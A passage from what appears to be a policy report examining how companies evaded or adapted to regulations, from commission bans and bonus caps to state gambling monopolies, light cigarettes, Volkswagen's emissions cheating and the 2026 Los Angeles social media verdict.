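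But fewer people got advice after the ban. Britain had about 40,000 investment advisers at the end of 2011 and about 31,000 a year later, as some retired before the new rules and several big banks stopped advising ordinary customers. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the government and the FCA published in 2016, reported that customers bought about two-thirds of retail investment products without advice, up from about 40% before the ban. The share of firms that asked for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from 13% to 32% in two years. Customers with small sums had paid for advice through commission, often without realising it, and many would not or could not pay an open fee. Going without advice may have kept some of them out of bad products and led others to leave their savings in cash for years.

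Many advisers now charge clients a percentage of their savings each year for continuing advice, which provides a steady income much like the yearly commission they once received from fund companies. Clients can see the fee and cancel it, which is an improvement. However, an adviser paid this way still earns more by persuading a client to invest than by telling them to pay off a mortgage. In 2024 St. James's Place, the largest British wealth manager, set aside £426 million for refunds to clients who might have paid for reviews that it had no record of providing.

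### Commission on car loans

British car dealers often arrange loans for the cars they sell. Before 2021, many lenders let the dealer choose the interest rate within a range and paid more commission for a higher rate. The FCA calculated in 2019 that this could add £1,100 in interest to a typical four-year loan of £10,000. The conflict of interest was more direct than with an ordinary sales commission, because the dealer earned more by giving the customer a worse deal.

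The FCA banned the link between car dealers' commission and the customer's interest rate from 28 January 2021, and expected this to save borrowers £165 million a year. That forecast would be hard to test with a simple before-and-after comparison, because the Bank of England began raising interest rates at the end of 2021. Dealers no longer gain by raising a customer's rate, but they still earn commission, usually a flat sum or a share of the amount borrowed, so they gain by selling a loan to someone who could pay cash.

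Dealers could recover some of the lost income by charging more for the car, but customers are more likely to notice that. Andreas Grunewald and colleagues (2020) found that American buyers responded less to the cost of a loan than to the price of a car, so dealers set low car prices and made up for them by charging more for loans.

The ban did not end problems with commission. The compensation scheme the FCA proposed in October 2025 included loans made as late as November 2024, partly because some lenders had paid very high commission or held exclusive deals that customers did not know about. The FCA estimated total compensation at £8.2 billion, or about £700 per loan, mostly for the older arrangements.

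### The cap on bankers' bonuses

After the financial crisis the European Union decided that large bonuses had encouraged bankers to take excessive risks. From 2014 it limited bonuses for senior staff and risk-takers to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed.

Banks raised fixed pay. HSBC gave its chief executive an allowance of £32,000 a week in shares, and other banks introduced similar "role-based" allowances. The European Banking Authority said in October 2014 that most of these allowances were really bonuses, and banks changed the terms. Among bankers who earned more than €1 million, average bonuses fell from roughly three times fixed pay in 2013 to 1.3 times in 2014.

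Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner (2023) compared bank executives affected by the EU's bonus cap with others who were not. Banks raised fixed pay to make up for the lost bonuses. The researchers found no reduction in risk-taking, although they called that evidence only suggestive.

If the rule was meant to weaken the reward for gambling with the bank's money, larger salaries and smaller bonuses were the intended result. Raising fixed pay was an evasion only if the aim was to pay bankers less. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports a similar approach for jobs with important tasks that an employer cannot measure. The lack of any visible fall in risk is therefore more disappointing than the lack of any fall in pay. Bonuses are only part of what executives stand to gain, since they also hold shares and may hope for promotion.

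The bonus cap also made it harder for banks to reduce pay after a bad year, because they can cut or claw back bonuses but cannot easily do the same with salaries. British regulators gave this reason when they scrapped the cap in October 2023.

### Apple's limit on tracking

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Early estimates suggested that only about a quarter of users agreed. Apple's rule cut the value of advertising in much the way Collins hopes a privacy law would.

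Meta said in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year, and its shares fell 26% in a day. Its revenue fell 1% that year, its first annual decline. Guy Aridor and colleagues (2024) found that online retailers that depended most on Meta's advertising lost more than a third of their revenue compared with less dependent ones. The rule thus hurt many small businesses that had no part in making addictive products.

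Reinhold Kesler (2022) found that developers increasingly charged users after the change, particularly through in-app payments. That supports Acemoglu and Johnson's prediction that less profitable advertising pushes companies towards other income. But in-app payments include loot boxes as well as subscriptions, so the new income need not come from a healthier product.

Meta instead tried to hold people's attention for longer. In July 2022 Mark Zuckerberg said that about 15% of what people saw in their feeds came from accounts they did not follow, and that the share would more than double by the end of 2023. In April 2023 the company said that its AI recommendations had increased time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since it launched Reels, its short-video feature. Competition from TikTok explains some of this, and probably most of it. Even so, Meta did not try less hard to keep its users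 after its ads became less valuable. It also rebuilt its targeting with AI and data from its own apps. By 2025 its revenue was about 70% higher than in 2021.

Other companies tried to get around the permission request. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues (2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found about as much tracking software in the new versions as in the old. They also found some apps using a phone's settings and characteristics to identify it without permission, which Apple's rules forbid. Apple's own advertising business did not have to show the same request, and in March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had applied the system.

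### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

Maryland was the first American state to tax digital advertising. Since 2022 it has taxed what companies earn from digital ads shown in the state, at rates rising from 2.5% for those with global revenue above $100 million to 10% for those above $15 billion. Legislators expected the tax to raise up to $250 million a year for schools.

Companies sued before the tax took effect. A county judge struck it down in October 2022, but the state's supreme court overturned that decision in May 2023 because the companies had not first used the state's tax appeals process. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the law violated companies' freedom of speech by forbidding them to list the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. That ruling left the tax itself in place, and companies have continued to contest it.

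Outside Maryland, companies have openly passed similar taxes on to their customers. Google adds 2% to the bill for ads shown in Britain and 5% for ads shown in Austria to cover each country's digital tax. An advertiser with no good alternative to Google will pay most of the tax.

The Maryland tax is unlikely to change how an app works. The state has under 2% of the American population, so a 10% tax there takes less than 0.2% of a platform's American advertising revenue. A platform would not drop autoplay everywhere to save that. Acemoglu and Johnson proposed a national rate of 50%, which no government has tried.

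### Which rules were easiest to avoid?

| Rule | Main response | Incentive that remained |
|---|---|---|
| British tobacco tax | Dearer premium brands, protected cheap ones | Profit on each packet |
| US settlement, 1998 | 45-cent price rise, then discounts | Profit on each packet |
| Canadian settlement, 2025 | Not yet known | Full profit on vapes and pouches |
| British online gaming duty | Smaller marketing budgets planned, a dispute over free plays | Heavy losers still worth the most |
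| Ban on investment commission | Yearly percentage fees | Reward for attracting savings |
| Ban on rate-linked car loan commission | Flat or percentage commission | Reward for selling a loan |
| EU bonus cap | Higher fixed pay | Shares and promotion |
| Apple's tracking limit | New targeting methods, payments in apps | Reward for attention |
| Maryland advertising tax | Lawsuits | Nearly all of it |

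The bonus cap was the easiest to avoid if its purpose was to cut pay, because banks and their staff both wanted to maintain pay and only had to call it something else. Tobacco taxes are hard to avoid legally, but sellers can easily pass them on to smokers. This does some good because smokers respond to higher prices, whereas passing a tax on to advertisers as a surcharge does not help a teenager watching videos.

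British online gambling companies avoided duty by moving offshore until 2014, when the government began taxing them according to where the customer was. The OBR lists this among the changes meant to discourage such moves. Illegal sites don't pay the duty, so the new rate depends on enforcement as much as a £5 stake limit does.

The car loan rule was narrower than the others and did not try to reduce what dealers earned. Lenders could obey it by paying dealers the same total in a form that no longer rewarded them for raising the customer's interest rate. Even a lender that only wanted to keep its dealers happy therefore had to remove the conflict of interest. The gaming duty, by contrast, took a large sum from the companies but left a pound from a heavy loser worth as much to them as a pound from anyone else.

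## Comparisons of companies, non-profits and state monopolies

The gaming duty, the tobacco settlements and the limits on commission all left profit-seeking companies in charge of the product. A government can go further and hand the product to a state company or a non-profit. If the pursuit of profit causes the harm, their customers should suffer less of it. Clean tests of this are rare, because governments that change the owner usually change the product too.

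### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why ownership can matter even when a government specifies what it wants. A government that needs a prison can employ the staff itself or pay a company to run it. The results differ only because no contract covers every situation, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. For example, a prison company can hire cheaper guards without breaking its contract.

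"The Proper Scope of Government" (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a manager who can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. A private owner keeps all the savings and bears none of the lost quality, so the owner cuts costs too far. A public manager needs the government's approval for each change, so the government can weigh the lost quality against the savings. But the manager gets at most half of any gain, and so makes too few changes of either kind.

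Suppose that cost-cutting effort worth e saves 8√e and does half as much damage to quality. The private owner maximises 8√e − e and chooses e = 16. This saves 32 but does 16 of damage and takes 16 of effort, so society gains nothing. The public manager receives half of the savings net of damage, which are 4√e, and chooses e = 1, so society gains 3. The most society could gain is 4, at e = 4. If the damage is only a quarter of the savings, society gains 8 under private ownership and 6.75 under public ownership.

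Hart and colleagues favour private contractors for rubbish collection, where careless work does little damage, and public ownership for maximum security prisons. A Tennessee evaluation found 214 injuries over 15 months in a private prison, compared with 21 and 51 in two state prisons, although the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

They also point out that a regulation is a kind of incomplete contract. A gambling regulator can cap stakes and slow the reels, but the operator decides everything the rules do not mention. The reasoning is similar to that of the prison model, although the harm there comes from cutting costs rather than raising revenue. The slot machine's owner keeps the extra revenue and does not bear the gambler's losses.

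The basic model assumes a government that wants only the public good. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who privatise too much because they take bribes, and politicians who privatise too little because they reward public-sector unions. They do not consider a finance ministry that wants the revenue from a harmful product.

### Nursing homes under private equity

Private equity firms buy companies mainly with borrowed money and aim to sell them within a few years. Fund managers typically keep 20% of the gain. When such a firm buys a nursing home from another profit-seeking owner, the new owner has a stronger incentive than the old one to raise profits quickly.

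Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. The firms tended to buy larger homes in cities, with lower quality ratings, so Gupta and colleagues compared each home before and after its purchase, allowing for yearly changes in its local area. They found no sign that the purchased homes were already changing differently from other homes before the purchase. They accept that this method only partly corrects for the firms' selection of homes, and it cannot show what would happen in homes the firms did not want.

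Homes also admitted healthier patients after a purchase, which would hide some of any rise in deaths. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how close they lived to a private equity home, which had little to do with how ill they were. Half of the patients went to a home within 4.8 miles of where they lived. Among those who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of those who lived relatively far away. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a difference in their death rates probably came from the homes.

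Without the distance method, private equity ownership appeared to raise deaths during the stay and the next 90 days by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. With the method, the increase was about 2 points, or 11%, which implies around 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years. Strictly, the larger estimate applies only to people who choose a nursing home because it is close, though a further analysis found a similar average for all the Medicare patients studied. Some patients did slightly better under private equity.

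The cause seems to be the kind of cost-cutting Hart and colleagues describe. Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Interest payments more than tripled. The government provides about three-quarters of a typical home's revenue, at daily rates that do not depend on the quality of care. Gupta and colleagues think the homes would behave differently if payments rewarded better outcomes, a rule that would change the incentives without a change of owner.

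Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies that compared the quality of care in for-profit and non-profit nursing homes. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant difference favoured the non-profits, while in three, every one favoured the for-profit homes. Many of the studies could not rule out that differences between the patients explained the results.

### Norway's slot machines

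In 2001 more than 100 private operators had about 19,000 slot machines in Norway's shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. The government decided to give Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, a monopoly on them. The operators challenged this in court and eventually lost. In July 2006, while the case continued, the government banned machines from taking banknotes, and a year later it removed the machines. From 2009 Norsk Tipping installed about a fifth as many machines of a new type, which required a personal card and stopped players at a loss limit.

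Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, estimated from telephone surveys of about 28,000 people that 18.7% played slot machines each year in 2005–2007 and 1.5% in 2008–2013. Between 2005 and 2008, calls to the national gambling helpline fell by nearly 70%, and total gambling revenue fell from NOK 11.7 billion to NOK 7.9 billion. Slot machines provided 45% of the 2005 total, or about NOK 5.3 billion. If revenue from other games would otherwise have stayed level, about 28% of the slot machine revenue moved to them.

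The share of people classed in surveys as moderate-risk or problem gamblers also fell, from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.6% in 2008 and 3.0% in 2013, although the surveys' methods varied. In *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009), a panel of 1,293 former slot machine players gambled less and had fewer gambling problems after the machines were removed.

However, the research institute SINTEF found no significant change in gambling among people who already had a problem. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013), a study of 99 patients at a Bergen clinic, found more severe problems among those who sought treatment after the ban. The ban may have made some gamblers worse off, or people with milder problems may no longer have needed treatment.

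The fall in harm cannot be credited to state ownership, because Norsk Tipping introduced new machines and never ran the private operators' old ones. The order of events suggests that the product mattered a great deal. Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, surveyed about 20,000 teenagers in each of three years around the banknote ban. Their gambling and gambling problems fell after the ban, while private operators still owned every machine. The next fall came when there were no machines, before Norsk Tipping introduced its own. The number of machines may matter less than their design, because in South Australia gambling revenue rose after the government limited how many each venue could have, according to the review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*.

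State ownership may still have helped by making strict rules possible. Private operators had fought the government in court for years. *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway* (Rossow and Hansen, 2016) lists compensation for lost revenue under the monopoly among the reasons the restrictions were politically feasible.

### One owner, several sets of rules

State ownership did not remove the need for rules. In 2016 the government limited each customer's losses with Norsk Tipping to NOK 20,000 a month (about €2,000 at the 2019 exchange rate), after several thousand people had been spending large sums, according to NewsInEnglish.no (2016). Some games have much lower limits, so researchers can compare games that have different rules but the same owner.

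Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024), in *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, analysed the 2019 accounts of about 40,000 Norsk Tipping customers. The table shows what share of the losses on each game came from its heaviest losers.

| Game | Monthly loss limit | Share of losses from the top 5% of players |
|---|---|---|
| Multix machines, in kiosks and pubs | NOK 2,700 | 26% |
| Belago machines, in bingo halls | NOK 4,400 | 24% |
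| KongCasino, online casino | NOK 20,000 across all games | 52% |
| Oddsen, sports betting | NOK 20,000 across all games | 66% |
| Lotto | NOK 20,000 across all games | 28% |

Gambling machines like Multix usually get much of their income from a few players who lose heavily, but Multix's low monthly loss limit prevents this. Its biggest loser lost NOK 32,400 over the year, the most that the limit of NOK 2,700 a month allows. The online casino, which has the same owner but a looser limit, gets half of its income from the top 5% of players. Lotto's income is less concentrated, even though it has no limit of its own, because it has only one or two draws a week.

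Foreign sites depend even more on people with gambling problems. Rossow and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which problem gamblers, 2.1% of those surveyed, accounted for 17% of the turnover of legal gambling and 46% of the turnover of foreign companies. The difference may be partly because people who want to lose more than Norsk Tipping allows use foreign sites instead. In a survey reported in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, very few Norsk Tipping customers said they gambled elsewhere after reaching the limit, but the survey would have missed anyone who had already left Norsk Tipping.

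The best evidence that ownership matters comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling monopoly, which has no sales motive. Since 2015 its staff have contacted heavy losers and encouraged them to think about their gambling. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomised trial with 1,003 matched customers in each group. Over a year, expected losses (what the odds imply that a customer will lose) fell by 30% among customers who got a phone call, 13% among those who got a letter and 7% among those who got neither. A company with shareholders has little reason to persuade its most profitable customers to lose less, although a regulator could require it to make the calls.

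Problem gambling has since risen and then fallen without a change of owner. Norsk Tipping opened an online casino in 2014 to draw gamblers away from foreign sites. The share of moderate-risk and problem gamblers rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019, as mobile gambling spread. Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising* reports that the number of people addicted to gambling had halved to 23,000 by the next survey, and that some of the games causing the most problems belong to Norsk Tipping. *Kasinobølge bekymrer ekspertene* (Johnsen, 2026) reports that experts are now worried about young men who seek help soon after turning 18 and who often began gambling as children.

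### Alcohol in state and private shops

Alcohol offers better comparisons, because some American states and Canadian provinces have privatised the sale of one kind of drink and kept others in state shops. Robert Hahn and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of these changes and found that sales per person of the privatised drinks rose by a median of 44%, while sales of the drinks that stayed in state shops fell by about 2%. The estimates varied widely, and some are disputed. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder (1991) found that wine sales in Iowa rose by 93% after privatisation, but Harold Mulford and colleagues (1992) looked at Iowa's sales again and found no lasting increase in drinking.

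Here too, more than the owner changes, because privatisation usually brings more shops and longer opening hours. When Washington State privatised spirits sales in 2012, the number of shops selling them rose from about 330 to more than 1,400. New fees also raised the price of a standard bottle by about 15%. In British Columbia, which allowed more private shops to open alongside the state ones, Tim Stockwell and colleagues (2011) estimated that each 20% increase in the density of private shops raised alcohol-related deaths by about 3%.

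A government could get much of the benefit of a state monopoly by using licences to limit the number and hours of private shops. But private retailers gain from each extra shop and will campaign for more. Costco spent more than $20 million supporting the ballot measure that privatised spirits sales in Washington State.

### Finland opens its market

Finland is giving up part of its gambling monopoly. Scott (2026), in *Finland's Gambling Reform Is A Test Of Digital Sovereignty*, argues that a state operator worked when people bet at kiosks and casinos, but stopped working online years ago, once Finns could reach foreign sites. From July 2027, licensed private companies will be able to offer online casino games and betting. The state company, Veikkaus, will keep its monopoly on lotteries and physical slot machines.

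Companies are keen to enter Finland's gambling market. By September 2026 the authorities had received 75 licence applications, 50% more than in June (Tupikova, 2026, *Finland Has 75 Gambling Licence Applications and Has Approved None*). A month later they had approved 12 and rejected none (Nordland, 2026, *Finnish regulator confirms 12 licence approvals, no rejections so far*).

The Finnish monopoly did not always restrain gambling. In 2019 Veikkaus had more than 18,000 slot machines, many of them in supermarkets and petrol stations. Private operators had run about as many in Norway, a country of similar size, before the government removed the machines. Finland did not require players to identify themselves at the machines until 2021.

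Norway is keeping its monopoly, so researchers will be able to compare it with Finland after 2027. Finland will also allow licensed companies to advertise and will bring some foreign sites under Finnish rules, so the comparison won't isolate the effect of ownership. If harm falls in Finland, the rules could be the cause even though more companies are seeking profit.

### Governments that need the sales

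State ownership removes private shareholders, but the government may want the money just as much. China's state tobacco company makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and the body that regulates tobacco in China is the same organisation under another name. In 2024 the industry produced about 1.6 trillion yuan in taxes and profits, equal to roughly 7% of government revenue. Nearly a quarter of Chinese adults smoke. Japanese law requires the government to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco.

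Ontario's government runs much of the province's gambling. Robert Williams and Robert Wood (2007) asked residents to keep diaries of their gambling and estimated that moderate and severe problem gamblers, about 5% of the population, provided about 36% of the revenue. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, faces similar pressure to protect its revenue. Science Norway reported that this revenue had grown by nearly 70% in five years, and that the company had given about 60% of its 2011 revenue to organisations. Sports clubs and charities that receive this money have a reason to oppose tighter limits.

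A state seller may still do less harm if it is bad at selling. After the Soviet Union collapsed, multinational tobacco companies bought many of its state cigarette factories. Anna Gilmore and Martin McKee (2005) found that smoking rose much more in the countries where the companies invested than in the others. The state factories had an incentive to sell cigarettes too, but they had little experience of advertising.

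### Proposals to take the profit out of tobacco

Tobacco researchers have designed schemes meant to avoid both private profit and a state that depends on revenue from sales. Ron Borland (2003) proposed a public agency that would be the only legal buyer of cigarettes from manufacturers and would supply all the shops. Companies would compete for the agency's orders and could no longer market to smokers. The agency could ask for less toxic products and drop brands that attracted teenagers. Manufacturers would still earn more by selling more, but they would lose most of their means of increasing sales.

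Callard, Thompson and Collishaw would replace the manufacturers as well. The enterprise they propose would differ from China's tobacco company in having a legal duty to reduce smoking, so falling sales would count as a success for its managers.

Gilmore, David Sweanor and the economist Robert Branston (2010) would leave the companies in private hands and cap the price they charge before tax, as British regulators do for water companies. The government would raise tobacco tax to make up the difference, so cigarettes would not become cheaper. For example, a packet might sell for £15, of which the company receives £3 and spends £1 on making and distributing it. With a cap of £1.50 and a tax rise of £1.50, the smoker still pays £15, but the company's profit falls from £2 to 50p. Recruiting a new smoker is then worth a quarter as much to the company. Branston and Gilmore later estimated that such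 a cap could raise about £500 million a year in Britain.

Each scheme has weaknesses. A price regulator has to know what cigarettes cost to make, and a multinational can inflate that figure by paying a sister company more for tobacco leaf. Buying out the industry could cost billions, and the buyer might also inherit its lawsuits. The jobs of a non-profit supplier's managers and staff would depend on people continuing to smoke, whatever its legal mandate. A later government could change that mandate to raise money, much as New Zealand's government repealed its tobacco law and counted on the revenue. If the supplier made cigarettes much less appealing, some smokers would buy from smugglers.

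No country has tried any of the three for tobacco. The nearest working example may be cannabis in Quebec, where a state company has sold it since 2018 with instructions not to encourage use. It has about 100 shops for 9 million people, while private retailers run more than 700 in Alberta, which has about half as many people. Quebec also has stricter rules on what shops may sell and who may buy it, so a lower rate of harm there could be due to state ownership or to the rules.

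## Company documents and court cases

Lawsuits can sometimes show why a company responded to a rule as it did, because a court can make the company hand over its memos and emails. Sales figures and surveys seldom explain this, though they can measure how customers responded. Lawyers present the most damaging documents, so these records are better evidence of what a company knew than of how it usually behaved.

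### "Light" cigarettes

In 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, began measuring the tar in cigarettes with a smoking machine. The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until only a short butt remained. From the early 1970s companies printed the results in their advertisements, and smokers believed that cigarettes with lower numbers were safer.

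Cigarette companies cheaply lowered the test results by piercing a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The testing machine gripped only the tip of the filter, so the holes stayed open, but smokers often cover them with their fingers and lips. Lynn Kozlowski and colleagues (1980) found that blocking the holes raised the yield of toxic substances by 59% to 293%.

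Smokers who left the holes open could take deeper puffs, and most had a reason to, because diluted smoke also contains less nicotine. Suppose the machine records 16 mg of tar from an ordinary cigarette and 8 mg from a light one with its holes open. A smoker who covers half the holes gets about 12 mg from the light one at the machine's puff size. With 50-millilitre puffs, the same smoker gets about 17 mg, more than the machine records for the ordinary cigarette.

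In 1975 a Philip Morris researcher recorded how people smoked Marlboro and Marlboro Lights. They took larger puffs on the Lights, and the researcher concluded that they had not reduced their smoke intake at all. The company kept selling Lights to people worried about their health. Cigarettes with 15 mg of tar or less grew from 2% of American sales in 1967 to more than 80% by 2000. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the change had benefited public health.

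The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had deceived the public for decades and had marketed light cigarettes as less harmful in order to keep people smoking. She banned words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. These began to appear in November 2017, after years of appeals. The government had also asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only orders to prevent future offences, so the companies kept those profits.

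The official test also helped the industry in court. In 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court overturned the Marlboro Lights judgment behind Philip Morris's $12 billion appeal bond, on the ground that the FTC had allowed companies to use terms like "lights." In this case, a weak product rule weakened an incentive rule by protecting the company that followed it.

American law banned the word "light" on cigarette packets from June 2010. Companies switched to colour names, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert (2014) found that a year after the ban, 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand.

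The American test only produced a number for advertisements, but the European Union used the same kind of test to enforce a legal limit of 15 mg of tar per cigarette from the end of 1992 and 10 mg from 2004. Manufacturers could meet the limit by adding more ventilation holes to the filter.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen broke a product rule that limited cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its engineers realised in 2006 that the diesel engine they were designing for the American market could not both meet the new limits and appeal to buyers.

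Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed schedule of speeds. The engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, which reduced wear on the equipment. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They improved the software so that it also checked for movement of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers.

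The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road rather than in a laboratory. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. In September 2015 it admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

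Volkswagen's first American settlement cost up to $14.7 billion for about 475,000 cars, or around $31,000 per car, far more than proper emissions equipment would have cost. Its worldwide costs passed €30 billion by 2020. Engineers at other carmakers could now see that a defeat device was not worth the risk, provided they expected regulators to find it.

In both cases the regulator measured a stand-in for the harm, and the companies lowered the measurement. Volkswagen's deception lasted less than a decade because a road test exposed it and the law already forbade it. Cigarette makers complied with their test for 40 years, until the FTC withdrew its approval of the test in 2008. Regulators have since moved their tests closer to real use. Since 2017 the EU has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. Canada makes tobacco companies report results from a second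 test that uses larger, more frequent puffs and blocks all the filter holes.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Social media companies hold most of the data on their products, and courts have begun to make it public. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. It was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). KGM began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

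The plaintiff's lawyers blamed design features, including infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*, report that jurors were told to ignore the posts and videos she had seen, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The documents showed what Meta's managers were aiming for. In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg set a goal of raising the time people spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Another 2015 email contained an estimate that four million children under 13 were using Instagram, which did not allow them to have accounts. An employee wrote that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017, and the attached slides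 listed "time spent" as a "top line goal" and under-13s as a "big bet", MLex reported. In a 2018 document, Meta staff wrote that to "win big with teens" the company had to attract them as "tweens".

Zuckerberg testified that Meta no longer sets goals for time spent. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), he said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. The documents are too old to show how Meta rewards its staff today, but they support the view that features such as infinite scroll followed from a target, because engineers whose managers want users to spend 12% more time have a reason to build features that achieve it.

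The company documents are weaker evidence that the features made KGM ill. Meta pointed to abuse at home and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google said she had watched YouTube's short videos for about a minute a day on average. The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which did not require the apps to be the only cause or even the main one.

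The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million, according to *Jury finds Meta, YouTube negligent in social media addiction trial* (Schulze and Leib, 2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused both companies a new trial in June, and they appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still overturn the verdict.

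### Why damages can be too small to change a design

During the trial, KGM's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a jar of M&Ms, each representing a billion dollars of the companies' worth. The jury's award was less than $10 million, or under a hundredth of one M&M. Meta, with yearly revenue of about $200 billion, takes in enough to cover its share in 11 minutes.

| Payment | Amount | Time Meta needs to earn it |
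|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico verdict, March 2026 | $375 million | 16 hours |
| Settlement with American states, August 2026 | $17 billion | 31 days |
| Largest possible EU fine, 6% of yearly revenue | $12 billion | 22 days |

A company that cares only about profit will drop a feature if keeping it costs more in expected damages than it brings in. Suppose autoplay and endless feeds add 2% to Meta's revenue, or about $4 billion a year. At $4.2 million a case, Meta would have to lose about 950 cases every year before removing them became profitable. About 2,000 similar lawsuits depended partly on the outcome of KGM's case. If Meta lost all of them at the same amount, it would owe a one-time total of $8.4 billion, or about two years of the extra revenue.

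Larger punitive awards would help only a little. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. At that ratio, the Los Angeles verdict would have been $30 million, and Meta would have earned its share in 55 minutes. Many people harmed by the apps will never sue, and those who do must wait. KGM won her verdict 14 years after she first used YouTube.

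Cases brought by governments involve more money. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and the state's attorney general said he would also ask the court to order changes to the apps. The $17 billion settlement ended a trial in Oakland, California. One exhibit in that trial was a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts the number of states that settled at 47, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* says the judge approved a deal with 29, so the rest may have settled separately.

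Even $17 billion is a payment for what Meta has already done. The American tobacco settlement, by contrast, charged companies for each packet of cigarettes they sold afterwards. Another hour of a teenager's attention is worth as much to Meta as before, unless it expects to be charged again for the same conduct. Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 when reports emerged that it would pay the FTC $5 billion over its handling of users' data. Investors had apparently feared something worse, such as a change to the business.

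### Changing the company as well as the product

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's framework recommends that courts change companies' internal governance and incentives as well as their products. The Los Angeles documents show why this might matter. If a court had banned autoplay in 2016 but left the 12% target in place, Facebook's engineers would have had to meet the target by other means. A court could instead forbid Meta from setting staff targets for the time minors spend on its platforms, or require it to test for harm and report the results to its board.

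Wells Fargo is a good example of what happens when a company punishes misconduct without changing the incentives behind it. The bank set its branch staff high targets for selling accounts, and staff met them partly by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, possibly as many as 3.5 million. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for this but kept the targets, and the false accounts continued. In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined it $185 million, less than 1% of its profit for the previous year. The publicity did far more damage, and within weeks the bank scrapped the targets.

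In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance. The restriction lasted until June 2025. It gave the directors a strong financial reason to fix the bank's controls, and regulators did not have to estimate the harm from each false account.

Governance orders can also add compliance procedures without changing a company's incentives. The FTC's 2019 order required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee and Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. It didn't change the advertising business, and Facebook kept collecting its users' data to target ads. An order that restricted performance targets or bonuses would address the incentives more directly, though a court would struggle to tell whether a target for "meaningful interactions" was really a target for time spent on the platform.

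### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act without a victim having to sue. The act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to physical and mental health. Like an outcome standard, it lets the company choose how to reduce a risk, but it sets no target, so the Commission has to judge whether the company has done enough.

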